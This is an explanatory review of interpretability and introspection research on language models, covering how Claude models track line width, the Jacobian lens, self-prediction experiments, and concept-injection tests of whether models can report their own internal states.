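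The best-studied count is the number of characters in a line of text. Anthropic researchers traced how one Claude model computes this count, and later asked another Claude model to report it.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines

Many documents, such as old emails and court rulings, have line breaks at a fixed width. To predict the next break, a model has to work out the width from earlier lines, track the number of characters in the current line, and determine whether the next word will fit. It receives only token IDs, which don't show these lengths. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They wrapped ordinary prose to widths from 15 to 150 characters. At every width, the model predicted the breaks correctly with high probability by the third line.

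The vector for each token already carries information about the token's length. In the first layer, several attention heads turn these lengths into a rough total. Each head attends to the last line break for the first few tokens of a line, then shifts its attention to more recent tokens. The attention that remains on the break therefore indicates roughly how many tokens have passed. Together, the heads compute something like

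$$\text{characters} \approx 4 \times (\text{tokens since the break}) + \text{correction}$$

where 4 is the average length of a token and the correction depends on whether the recent tokens are longer or shorter than average. Five heads in the first layer predict the true count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and 11 heads across the first two layers reach 0.97. So the model does make a rough token count, though only for the current line and only as a step towards another number.

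Gurnee and colleagues averaged the hidden states for each character count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages form a twisting curve, which fits almost entirely into six dimensions. If the averages lay on a straight line, high counts would require very large vectors, or neighbouring counts would be hard to tell apart. The curve keeps the vectors similar in size and still separates the counts. The count is not exact, and probes on the early layers are typically off by about five characters.

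The model represents the width of the earlier lines on a similar curve. An attention head compares the current line's character count with this width by rotating one curve relative to the other, so that the vector for a count lines up with the vector for a slightly larger width. The head then attends strongly to the earlier line break only when the current line is nearly full. Several heads do this with different offsets, because one head alone gives much the same output for 5 characters remaining as for 17.

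The model also needs the length of the word it is about to write. Near the end of the network, it represents this length and the number of characters remaining in nearly perpendicular directions. A flat boundary then separates the combined states where the word fits from those where it is too long and the line should break.

To test whether the model uses the count, the researchers removed the count's directions from the hidden states at an early layer. Predictions got much worse at line breaks and hardly changed elsewhere. They also altered the count in a prompt whose last line stood at 42 characters. The next word would have been "aluminum", which didn't fit, so the model predicted a break. With $\mu_c$ as the average hidden state for a count of $c$, they made the substitution

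$$h \leftarrow h - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

in three early layers. This changed whether the model broke the line, even when they altered only the six dimensions that contain the curve. The probes on repeated apples had no such intervention behind them.

### Line counts in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the same count in models that anyone can download. It wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters per line, checked whether each model predicted the line breaks, and fitted probes for the number of characters since the last break.

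| Model | Correct line breaks | Best probe $R^2$ | Layer of best probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.868 | 11 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.852 | 5 |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.724 | 6 |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 0.744 | 3 |

The GPT-2 models got only 12% to 20% of the breaks right. Even the largest did far worse than the smaller Pythia-410m, so T-Tech suspects that training data matters more than size. The average states again form a smooth curve in most of the models, but the layers where the count is easiest to read come later than in Haiku.

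T-Tech reproduced the behaviour and the geometry, but not the causal result, because it did not alter any hidden states. That matters because the two Pythia models have almost the same probe scores, yet one predicts far more of the breaks. All the lines were 150 characters wide, so the test also doesn't show whether these models adjust to other widths, as Haiku does.

### Reading what a model is disposed to say

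In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 how long its lines were, which neither of the previous two studies did. They examined the model's hidden states as it answered, using a new method called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens.

Suppose a researcher nudges the hidden state very slightly at layer $l$ and position $t$. The nudge passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final hidden state at that position and at later positions $t'$. The Jacobian is a table of derivatives that records how much each number in the final state moves for each number in the earlier one. In any single prompt, it partly reflects what the model happens to be doing there. The researchers therefore averaged it over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

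$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{t'}^{(L)}}{\partial h_t^{(l)}}\right]$$

To read a hidden state $h$ from layer $l$, they multiply it by this matrix and apply the model's usual output step:

$$\text{lens}(h) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U \cdot \text{norm}(J_l\,h)\big)$$

The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, giving a ranked list of the tokens that such a state makes the model more likely to say, now or later, on average across contexts. The logit lens is the special case in which $J_l$ leaves the state unchanged.

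The two lenses differ mainly before the late layers. *J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the Hugging Face website, compares them on Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, with a prompt about the animal that spins webs. "Spider" stands out under the logit lens only after layer 26, while "spiders" ranks first under the J-lens from layer 22 to layer 24.

Each token in the vocabulary has its own J-lens direction at each layer. There are more tokens than dimensions, so combining enough directions could reproduce any hidden state. The researchers therefore define the J-space as the set of states produced by adding positive amounts of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. The J-space shares its dimensions with everything else in the residual stream, and it accounts for less than 10% of the variation in Sonnet 4.5's hidden states.

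The researchers can also use the directions to exchange one concept for another. They measure how much of each of two directions a state contains, swap the two amounts, and leave the rest of the state alone. If the columns of $V$ are the two directions, then

$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h \leftarrow h + V(\tilde{c} - c)$$

where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, $c$ holds the two amounts and $\tilde{c}$ holds the same amounts in reverse order. When Sonnet 4.5 had to complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, swapping "spider" for "ant" changed its answer from 8 to 6. Neither word was in the prompt.

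### The part of a concept that reaches the answer

In the main test of self-report, the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as sports, and then name it. "Soccer" ranked high under the J-lens just before the model answered "Soccer". When the researchers swapped "Soccer" with "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby".

This alone is not very surprising, because the method selects directions by their effect on the model's output. A more informative test is whether other directions that represent the same concept work equally well. The researchers made concept vectors using Lindsey's method and split each one into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part contained a median of only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance.

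The researchers then repeated the swaps with each part, rescaled to the same size. Swapping the J-space part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 88% for the J-lens directions themselves. Swapping the remainder did so in only 5%, and that rate fell to zero when the researchers also stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space at later layers.

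The rescaling somewhat exaggerates the contrast. A part with 6% to 7% of the variance has roughly a quarter of the full vector's length, so the researchers had to strengthen it about fourfold relative to the remainder. The 59% therefore shows that these directions are unusually effective for their size. It does not show that such a small part would have had the same effect at its natural strength. *J-Space* also points out that a share of variance is not a share of information. The zero is more informative, since it suggests that the remainder affects the answer only through the J-space.

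The researchers found much the same in a version of Lindsey's injection test. They started the model's reply with a claim to have detected a thought and let the model name the thought. With nothing injected, its most likely answer was "elephant", which had already ranked high under the J-lens while the model was reading the question. So this false report may also have drawn on the model's hidden states. When the researchers added a J-lens direction, such as the one for "lightning", to the hidden states over the question, the model named the added concept in most trials. The J-space part of a concept vector worked nearly as well, while the rest of the vector rarely worked, even at several times the strength. This tests only whether the model can name an injected concept, because the researchers supplied the claim of detection.

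### Asking for the width of a line

The line-width experiment used 11 short passages with line breaks. The model had to continue the text, say how many characters a line contained, or give the first letter of that number. All three tasks require some estimate of the line's length, but only the second requires the model to state it.

For each task, the researchers looked for numbers among the top three tokens under the J-lens. They also ran the model with a swap that replaced each number in the forties with the corresponding number in the sixties. The table shows the results for one passage.

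| Task | Positions with a number in the top three | Normal result | Result after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | 0 | Breaks the line at about the right place | No change |
| State the number of characters | 20 | "46" | "65" |
| Give the number's first letter | More than 20 | "F" | "S" |

Across the 11 passages, the model did all three tasks correctly nearly every time. Numbers almost never appeared in the J-space when the model was continuing the text. They appeared when it had to state the count, and most often when it had to work out the first letter. In the two tasks with a question, swapping the number reliably changed the answer to match.

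In the first-letter task, the model never outputs a number, yet it seems to represent one internally and use it. This matters because the J-lens finds words that a model is likely to output, so the numbers it finds in the second task could simply be the answer in preparation. The first-letter task is only a coarse check on accuracy, because "F" is correct for every number from forty to fifty-nine. The intervention in the second task changed 46 to 65, whereas an exact swap would have given 66, so it moved the count to the right range without controlling it precisely.

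The lack of any effect on line breaks is weaker evidence than it looks. If no number is active in the J-space, exchanging the amounts of two numbers exchanges two values close to zero, which should have little effect.

A parallel experiment with eight passages avoids this problem. The model read a passage in Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared under the J-lens whatever the task was, so swapping it for "French" changed something that was clearly present. After the swap, the model said that the passage was in French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed when a French sentence interrupted the text, so these routine tasks did not depend on what the swap changed.

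The same pattern holds for grammar. In one passage, the next word had to be an adjective. When the researchers asked for the next word, the model supplied an adjective, but "adjective" never ranked high under the J-lens. When they asked what part of speech the next word would be, "adjective" appeared at three positions in the passage. The passage was identical both times, so the question must have caused the difference. Questions about verb tense, dialect and tone had similar effects.

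### What an unreported count can mean

These results contradict the simplest form of the learned-text view, at least for line widths. A model that merely wrote a plausible number would not change its answer from 46 to 65 when researchers altered its hidden states but not the text.

They also add a possibility missing from the late-loss view, in which the right number is ready for output but other processing outweighs it. When Sonnet 4.5 wraps text, the number is apparently not in a reportable form at all, because the task doesn't require it. A model may still be using a count even if it doesn't mention one or no number appears under a lens. Researchers would have to ask for the count before they could conclude much from its absence.

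This doesn't explain the wrong answer to the fox question, because the user asks for the token count outright. If the model has an accurate count, either the question failed to bring it into the J-space or something displaced it afterwards. Applying the J-lens to the fox question might show which. If "16" never appeared, the count either didn't exist or never took a reportable form. If "16" appeared in the middle layers and "14" later replaced it, that would support the late-loss view.

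A model may also be able to report a result but not how it reached it. Dehaene and Naccache, in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, recall that Claude's explanation of how it adds two numbers bears little resemblance to the method it uses. They compare this with visual illusions that distort what people say they see but not necessarily how they move their hands. A model that answers "46" might well explain that it counted the characters one by one, even if its attention heads had estimated the count from token lengths.

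### From characters to tokens

Character counts may be an unusually favourable case. Fixed-width text is common in training data, and a model can predict it better by tracking the length of each line. The total number of tokens in a passage has no such obvious use. The closest count in Haiku's circuit is the rough number of tokens since the last line break, and nobody has tested whether Haiku can report it when asked.

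It is also unclear whether the reported count is the one that controls the line breaks. Sonnet 4.5 might bring its existing count into the J-space when asked, or make a separate count for the answer. The researchers favour the first explanation, but they have not found how anything enters the J-space. A direct test would be to shift the model's position on the counting curve, as in the "aluminum" prompt, and then ask the model for the width. If the reported number also changed, the answer would depend on the same count. The published experiments come close, but they alter the curve in one model and the J-space in another.

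With only eleven passages, even a perfect record would be compatible with a true success rate of about 75%. The results were also less precise when the researchers told models to count each line silently, so a question can evidently retrieve a count that is inexact. After one 40-character line, "forty" appeared under the J-lens together with 39, 41, 43, "fifty" and "thirty". For Claude Opus 4.5, the top-ranked numbers matched the true width between 14% and 56% of the time, depending on the wording of the instruction.

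The J-lens may also be a poor tool for numbers in particular. In another experiment, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues swapped countries, months, animals and number words in prompts that asked various questions about them. Swaps at normal strength produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and number words did worst. The researchers suggest that the model may process small numbers outside the J-space, or may represent them in directions that don't match its number tokens. In the second case, a token count could be available for report without appearing under the lens.

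### What the outside commentators dispute

Anthropic published the paper with invited responses, collected in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The paper compares the J-space to the "global workspace" in a theory of human consciousness. According to this theory, most processing in the brain is automatic, and information becomes available for speech and reasoning only when it enters a shared workspace.

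Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, are the most enthusiastic. They describe the character count as a neat case of normally automatic information becoming accessible on demand. Their doubts are mostly about how far the comparison with the brain extends, since, for example, information passes through a model's layers in only one direction. Those doubts matter for claims about consciousness but have little bearing on whether a model can report a count.

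Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who study whether AI could be conscious, raise a more relevant objection. They accept that some representations are available for report and reasoning, but are not yet convinced that these form a single system. Different contents might become available through separate mechanisms and share little except that they all make certain words more likely. A lens built around words would find them all and make them look like one group.

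If they are right, we can infer little about token counts from success with line widths, since each kind of fact might need its own route into the answer. This would fit Lindsey's suggestion that models have several narrow circuits. A shared system would make the result more encouraging, because a count that entered it could then be used in many ways. The paper reports attention heads that are especially good at carrying J-space contents between positions, but the commentators find this inconclusive because the scores are averages, so the heads could be carrying only some of the contents.

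Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the internals of language models, is convinced that models have some kind of working memory and that the J-lens gives partial access to it. He tried several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. Swaps in the self-report test had a weak effect in the expected direction. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, and he thinks this may be because of mistakes in the replication or because the model is less capable. On questions that needed an intermediate fact, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate one, so that test did not show that the model was reasoning in steps.

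Nanda's replication did not cover the line-width experiment. That experiment might be hard to repeat on many open models because, as he notes, they often split numbers into single digits. A model with no token for "46" has no J-lens direction for it. Researchers could look for "forty" instead, or use a method that covers longer expressions. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues tried one called the template lens, which derives a direction for a word from the model's average hidden state just before that word would come next. In their tests, it read concepts of up to four tokens about as well as single-token ones, although it sometimes picked up the model's final answer before the intermediate steps.

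## Whether self-reports use anything an outsider could not infer

Sonnet 4.5's answer of "46" depended on its hidden states, since researchers could change it to "65" without touching the text. But anyone with the passage can count the characters, so the answer doesn't show that the model has privileged access. To test for privileged access, researchers give an outsider the same question and compare the results.

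The temperature judgement shows why self-reports should be compared with an outsider's guesses. Song, Lederman and colleagues asked models to write either a "crazy" or a "factual" sentence and then report their temperature. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results as showing that the models generally reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting was. A different model that read the same prompt and sentence judged the temperature just as well.

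### Predicting one's own behaviour

The same comparison works for a model's behaviour. Let $A(i \to j)$ be the accuracy with which model $i$ answers questions about model $j$. If both models have the same text and the same record of $M_1$'s behaviour, privileged access predicts that

$$A(M_1 \to M_1) > A(M_2 \to M_1)$$

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, reported the first strong positive result of this kind. They gave a model a prompt such as "Near the summits of Mount" and asked for the second character of the reply it would write. If the model would have continued with "Fuji", the right answer is "u". They also asked whether the reply would be an even number, or would favour the option that makes more money. The models had to answer without writing out any steps.

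Before fine-tuning, the models were about as accurate as always guessing the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. On types of prompt not in the training examples, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. They also trained models on each other's behaviour, with the same number and mix of examples.

| Behaviour to predict | Model predicting itself | Other model predicting it |
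|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B's short replies | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o's short replies | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |
| Whether Llama 3.1 70B changes its answer when asked "Are you sure?" | 74.5% | 76.5% (GPT-4o) |

For short replies, each model predicted itself better than the other model could, so a difference in capability can't explain the gap. More data didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. However, the much weaker GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points.

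The trained models could also estimate how often they would give each answer. Suppose a model asked to name an animal writes "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. The second letter is then "a" 70% of the time. The training examples contained only the most likely answer, so they gave no information about these percentages. Yet on one task of this kind, self-prediction training cut Llama's average error from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points, while cross-prediction training reduced it only to 21.3.

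A model might predict its own behaviour well by memorising a description of itself. To test this, Binder and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had learned to predict its own behaviour and trained it on 1,000 replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also changed its replies to other prompts. None of the new examples asked the model about itself, so a memorised description would have been out of date. On prompts where its reply had changed, the model's predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

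This result also helps with a problem in the main comparison. GPT-4o and Llama come from different companies, and each may be bad at imitating the other for reasons unrelated to introspection. The retrained GPT-4o differs from the earlier version by only 1,000 training examples, and its predictions still fit its own behaviour better than they fit the earlier version's.

#### Where self-prediction fails

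The advantage disappears when the reply is long. Even after training, the models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of the main character in their story, or the length of their reply. The example question about length offered only three options: 1 to 10 words, 11 to 20, or more than 20.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. A model may work out "Fuji" in its middle layers and then extract the second letter, "u", in later ones. It could do this for a word but not for a whole review, which takes many passes through the network to write. Binder and colleagues did not look inside the models to check this explanation.

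If they are right, it is debatable how much the models know about themselves. Singh and colleagues accept that self-simulation would satisfy their condition of privileged access, but they don't consider it second-order, because the "u" comes from "Fuji" and not from a representation of the model's own state. Whether self-simulation counts as privileged access also depends on what the outsider is allowed to do. Anyone who can run Llama can give it the prompt and read the second letter of the reply. MIT CSAIL's definition allows this, so a simulation that others could also run does not count as privileged access.

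Binder and colleagues also tried their trained models on the Situational Awareness Dataset, a collection of tests of what models know about themselves and their circumstances. In one test, Predict Tokens, a model has to predict its own output tokens. Self-prediction training raised GPT-4o's score from 0.26 to 0.41, while control training on similar tasks that didn't require introspection left it at 0.26.

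This is the study's closest result to a token-level fact, but it concerns which tokens the model would write, not how many it has read. Binder and colleagues note that the task is very similar to the training. GPT-4o's score on the whole dataset rose only from 0.47 to 0.48, so there is little reason to expect this training to help with the fox question.

### Later tests of trained models

The main positive results since 2024 have come from models that researchers trained to introspect. Song, Hu and Mahowald tested models without such training by comparing their answers about language with their probabilities, and found no comparable advantage over an outsider.

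Singh and colleagues consider a 2025 study by Plunkett and colleagues the most carefully controlled of these. Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose between items such as condos or refrigerators on behalf of 100 imaginary people. Each person had random weights for five attributes of the item, and the training examples showed the choices but never the weights. When asked later how much each attribute mattered, the models' answers correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights that drove their choices. Training on accurate self-reports raised these correlations to 0.74 and 0.75 for people whose weights the models had not been trained to report.

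Because the weights were random, the models could not have guessed them from common sense, and models that had not seen the choices did no better than chance. The models also made their choices and their reports in separate conversations, so they couldn't infer the weights from their earlier answers. But an outsider with a large sample of the choices could work out the weights by regression, which is how the researchers measured them. The models therefore have privileged access only compared with an outsider who sees a single conversation.

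Other researchers train models to explain their own features and circuits. MIT CSAIL reports that models explain themselves better than other models can explain them, especially when there is little training data, and expects this to hold for many kinds of explanation because a model already works with its own representations. Singh and colleagues agree about the cause but think the advantage shows no special ability to introspect. They think it follows from the architecture, because a second model must first learn to translate those representations.

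The practical value of this training is also uncertain. Most studies test whether a model reports that a hint changed its answer, where there is one possible cause and one possible effect. According to *Training models to predict and explain*, nobody has shown that training models to explain the causes of their behaviour carries over to a truly new task.

### Labels taken from hidden states

Predicting a reply tests access to hidden states only indirectly. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, asked models about the states themselves. They borrowed the idea from neurofeedback, in which people see a live measure of their brain activity and learn to regulate it.

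They took sentences describing moral or immoral behaviour and recorded a model's hidden states as it read each one. They averaged these states over the sentence to get $\bar{h}$, chose a direction $w$ and a cut-off $\theta$, and gave the sentence the label

$$y = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } w \cdot \bar{h} > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The model saw a series of labeled sentences, but no explanation of what the labels meant. It then had to label a new sentence.

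Llama-3.1-8B got better at this with more examples. It did best when $w$ was a direction that separates moral from immoral sentences. It also did fairly well with some directions that have no clear meaning, particularly those along which the hidden states vary most. Its accuracy stayed well below what an ideal observer of the hidden states could achieve. Li and colleagues concluded that models can monitor a small part of their internal activity.

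#### The reanalysis

Singh and colleagues point out that the labels may also be predictable from the sentences. The model computes its hidden states from the text, so the text also determines any label based on those states. For example, "I told my baby I hated her when she cried" will probably fall on the immoral side of the moral direction, and a reader could learn that pattern from the examples without access to hidden states.

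They therefore fitted simple classifiers to the token vectors before the first layer. These vectors show which tokens are in the sentence, but the model has not yet processed the tokens together. With the same number of examples, the classifiers predicted the labels for the highest-variance direction at least as well as the model did.

For the moral direction, they shuffled the moral and immoral labels before fitting $w$. This produced an arbitrary direction that still exists in the hidden states but doesn't correspond to anything obvious in the text. The model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always guessing the more common label.

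Li and colleagues could reply that the drop in the shuffling result is compatible with their claim that models can monitor only some of their states. An arbitrary direction probably accounts for little of the variation in the hidden states, and they had already found that models report such directions less well. The classifier result is more damaging because it concerns a direction that models report well and shows that the task doesn't require access to hidden states. The model may still have used such access, and Singh and colleagues allow that a better version of the task might demonstrate that access.

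Singh and colleagues found the same problem in a study of conflicting beliefs by Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*. In that study, a model knows that the capital of France is Paris, but the prompt contains evidence for Rome. The researchers measured how strongly the hidden states favoured each city, sorted the results into three levels, and had the model predict the level from examples. Llama 3 70B predicted the level correctly 46% of the time for the true answer and 54% for the false one. A classifier that saw only the vectors for "France" and "Rome" scored 50% and 55%. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifier relied on simple properties such as how common the names are.

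To address the possibility that the model was only matching patterns in the text, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues left the text unchanged and inserted a hidden state representing the false answer. The model's reports shifted accordingly, which shows that they depend on something internal. But if the model estimates the level from the names, inserting a state for "Rome" could change the estimate without the model using the strength of its belief.

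### True reports by the wrong path

Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, give this problem its name. Researchers who change a state and see the report change usually assume the following chain:

$$\text{intervention} \to \text{state} \to \text{report}$$

But the intervention may have two separate effects:

$$\text{intervention} \to \text{state} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{intervention} \to \text{report}$$

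The report is then true, and it changes whenever the state changes, but it doesn't depend on the state.

For example, training a model to take risks may also teach it that it takes risks. If its preference for risk then vanished, the model would still call itself risk-seeking. The same could be true of the reports about condos and refrigerators. Similarly, a hint in a prompt may affect a model's answer and also lead the model to mention the hint, without either causing the other.

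Morris and Plunkett think this matters for safety because training can't give a model a stored fact for every situation. A model that reports its actual state should stay accurate in unfamiliar situations, while one that repeats a stored description might not.

They propose that researchers look for an intervention that changes the state and could plausibly produce a correct report only through that state. When they wrote, they thought only Lindsey's concept injection met this standard, and only for the model's reports of detecting something, because a vector for "bread" is unrelated to the idea of being injected.

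Derek, a commenter on the post, disagreed. Suppose someone bets you $1,000 that you can't work the word "aardvark" naturally into your play. If the play has a scene in which a surgeon stimulates a patient's brain and asks whether the patient feels anything, you could have the patient say yes and describe an aardvark, although you aren't seeing one yourself. Similarly, an injected concept might incline a model to say "yes" because that lets it mention the concept. Morris and Plunkett amended their post to acknowledge the objection.

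Lindsey's reworded prompt let the model discuss any concept after a "no", which makes it less likely that the model says "yes" only because that answer lets it bring up the injected concept. Another comment suggests a stricter version, in which the researcher claims to be injecting thoughts about a different concept. A model that answers "yes" only for that reason would then be more likely to say "no".

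The line-width experiment has a similar weakness, because swapping numbers in the J-space also makes the model more likely to write the new number.

### What eight open models reported

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, combined several of these controls. He gave eight open models, with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, questions from standard benchmarks. He altered part of the computation, usually the residual stream at layer 16, and asked the model whether anything had changed. He also ran three comparisons:

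- The same question with nothing altered, to catch models that always say yes.
- A random change that disturbs the output about as much as the real one, to catch models that notice only general damage.
- A separate, unaltered copy of the model that sees only the text, to show what an outsider could infer.

He scored the models by

$$\text{AUROC} = P(g_{\text{altered}} > g_{\text{unaltered}}) + \tfrac{1}{2} P(g_{\text{altered}} = g_{\text{unaltered}})$$

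where $g$ is how strongly the report indicates a change. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. Over 11,216 pairs of trials, the models scored about 0.5007, and Ferrara's statistical test puts any advantage over guessing below 0.15 percentage points.

A linear probe at layer 16 distinguished altered from unaltered runs with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B and 75.0% in Mistral-7B, and probes at later layers made no errors on 48 test cases. Ferrara also trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B to report such alterations. It was right on all 100 unaltered trials and all 100 altered trials, which used alterations it had not seen in training. He concludes that the information is present but doesn't reach the report.

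The result is firmest for Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, which supplied all 11,216 pairs. The test of all eight models found no overall effect, but it produced only 508 usable pairs, and some models rarely gave an answer that Ferrara could score. Qwen2.5-7B was the only model in which the random change's effect on the output closely matched that of the real change. The text-only copy was also a weak outsider because it saw only the benchmark question in the main test. A better outsider would matter only if the models had succeeded, but their reports were no better than guesses.

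Qwen2.5-7B answered "no" on almost every trial. Such a strong default could hide a small shift towards "yes", as in the experiments by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues. Ferrara found some sign of this in the model's stated confidence, which was lower when he had altered its internal states. Confidence distinguished altered from unaltered trials with an AUROC of 0.647.

The layer at which the researcher makes the change also matters. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, had OLMo 3 32B read nine sentences and say which one they had altered internally. The model was right 89.6% of the time when they made a strong change at the first layer, but only 37.7% of the time when they made an equally strong change at the seventh. Ferrara tried other layers in three of his models and still found nothing, but his models were smaller and his question was different.

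Rubin and colleagues also give a reason to interpret the probe results cautiously. In a version of OLMo with random weights, a probe found the altered sentence 37.2% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing, so even an untrained network can evidently carry a trace of the change.

### A design that could satisfy both sides

Skeptics of model introspection want a test that no outsider could pass and that an intervention can't bypass, while those who think models have some introspective access want the test to target a state the model actually uses, with a measure sensitive enough to detect a weak signal.

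Aoki and colleagues designed a task in which an outsider reading the text could not infer the internal state being measured. Models repeated one fixed sentence for 50 turns and received a score after each turn, with instructions to make it as high as possible. The score came from a probe on the hidden states, for example one for positive sentiment, and nothing in the text revealed this. In some cases the scores moved in the rewarded direction, but the effects were small and inconsistent across four models. The task is very demanding, though, because the models had to discover an unnamed state from a number and then control it. They might fail at this even if they could report a more familiar state.

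A fairer test would be to shift a model's internal character count and then ask it for the line width. If researchers moved the count from 42 to 60, an outsider with the text would still say 42. A complete record of the model's ordinary behaviour wouldn't help the outsider, because the researchers would choose the size of the shift at random. If the model's answer followed the shift, the model would be using information the outsider lacks.

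To rule out a bypass, the researchers could make the same shift before asking the model to name any number up to 100. If those answers also drifted towards 60, the shift would be affecting the numeral directly. They could also undo the change to the count at a later layer and leave the shift's other effects in place. If there is no bypass, the answer should then return to 42.

Ferrara's comparisons would fit easily into this design. Random changes of equal impact should make the answers less accurate without moving them towards 60, and small shifts should move them slightly. Measuring the probabilities of different numbers at several layers would detect a signal too weak to change the written answer.

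Singh and colleagues would still want evidence that the model represents the count as a fact about its own processing. They suggest checking whether other parts of the model use such a representation, for example to hedge an answer when the processing is unreliable. Here, researchers could make the count noisy and see whether the model expresses less confidence in the number it gives.

Researchers could also use this design to test privileged access with token counts, if they can first find a token count that the model uses internally. Suppose they raised GPT-4o's internal count for the fox sentence from 16 to 20, and it answered "20". That error would be better evidence of introspection than a correct answer.

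## Whether models recognise a change in their own states or only a disturbance

Reports about injected concepts are still the best-tested reports that an outsider could not match, since no published experiment seems to have shifted a model's internal character count and then asked it for the line width. In Lindsey's experiment, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 reported the injected concept correctly on about 20% of trials. Other researchers have since repeated the experiment on open models, and they disagree about what it means when a model answers "yes" to whether it detects an injected thought.

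There are at least three possible explanations. The injection may push the model towards "yes" whatever the question. The model may notice that its processing is unusual, without detecting what has changed or why. Or it may recognise the injected concept as part of its own state. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Explanation | Injection, then an unrelated question | Injection, then a question about a different concept | Strange prompt, no injection |
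|---|---|---|---|
| General push | More "yes" | More "yes" | No change |
| Anomaly detection | No change | More "yes" | More "yes" |
| Recognition | No change | No change | No change |

Steering alone makes the injected word more likely, so a model could name it correctly without recognising a change in its own state. If this is the only reason models name the word correctly, correct names should become rare when researchers stop the injection before the reply begins.

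### A push towards "yes"

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, found an almost pure case of this push in Llama-3.1-8B. They injected a concept while the model read a sentence, then asked whether it had detected an injected thought there. They measured the gap between the scores of the two possible answers:

$$g = \text{logit}(\text{yes}) - \text{logit}(\text{no})$$

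Without an injection, the gap was −3.96, a clear "no". The strongest injection at the first layer raised it by 3.19, to −0.77, so the model would still have answered "no" on average. After the researchers corrected for the model's usual preference for "no", this looked like 97.3% accuracy.

They then made the same injections before factual questions, including Lindsey's question about breathing underwater. The gap rose by 3.22. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shifts for the two kinds of question differed by only 0.01 on average and had a correlation of 0.999. The injections therefore pushed the model towards "yes" whether or not the question was about injected thoughts.

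The forum post *Introspection or entropy?* extends this comparison to 14 open models from five families. On average, injection moved answers to the detection question towards "yes" by only 0.013 more than it moved answers to the factual questions, a difference indistinguishable from zero. But the difference ranged from +4.14 for a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters to −2.83 for one with 32 billion, so the average is a poor guide to any particular model.

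The post's author thinks that injections make models less certain of any answer. In the simplest version of this idea, an injection multiplies the original gap $g_0$ by a factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, so the shift is

$$\Delta g = (\lambda - 1)\,g_0$$

With $\lambda = \tfrac{1}{2}$, a firm "no" at −4 moves up by 2, and a firm "yes" at +4 moves down by 2. A model that firmly denies injected thoughts would then seem to detect them.

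To test this, the author reversed the questions, asking the models whether the Earth is round and whether the trial was a control trial with no injection. A push towards "yes" should strengthen the answer that the Earth is round, while growing uncertainty should weaken it. The answer weakened in Qwen-8B, Qwen-235B and Gemma-27B but strengthened in Gemma-1B and Mistral-123B. Qwen-14B became more likely to call a trial with an injection a control trial. The results look more orderly when plotted by question, because the original gap predicts most of the shift.

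The original gap also matters for Lindsey's control questions, where the answer may be too obviously "no" for a push towards "yes" to show. Suppose an injection raises the gap $g$ by 3. If $g$ starts at −10, the probability of "yes" rises from 0.005% to 0.09%, which is too small a change to notice in the answers. If $g$ starts at −2, the probability rises from 12% to 73%.

#### Larger models and stranger questions

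A general push toward answering "yes" does not explain the results for two much larger open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, asked each model 20 control questions over 15,000 trials with injections. Among the questions each model normally answered "no", injection clearly raised the rate of "yes" on only one. For Qwen, the question was whether it had a special interest in fruits, and for Llama, whether snakes have eyelids.

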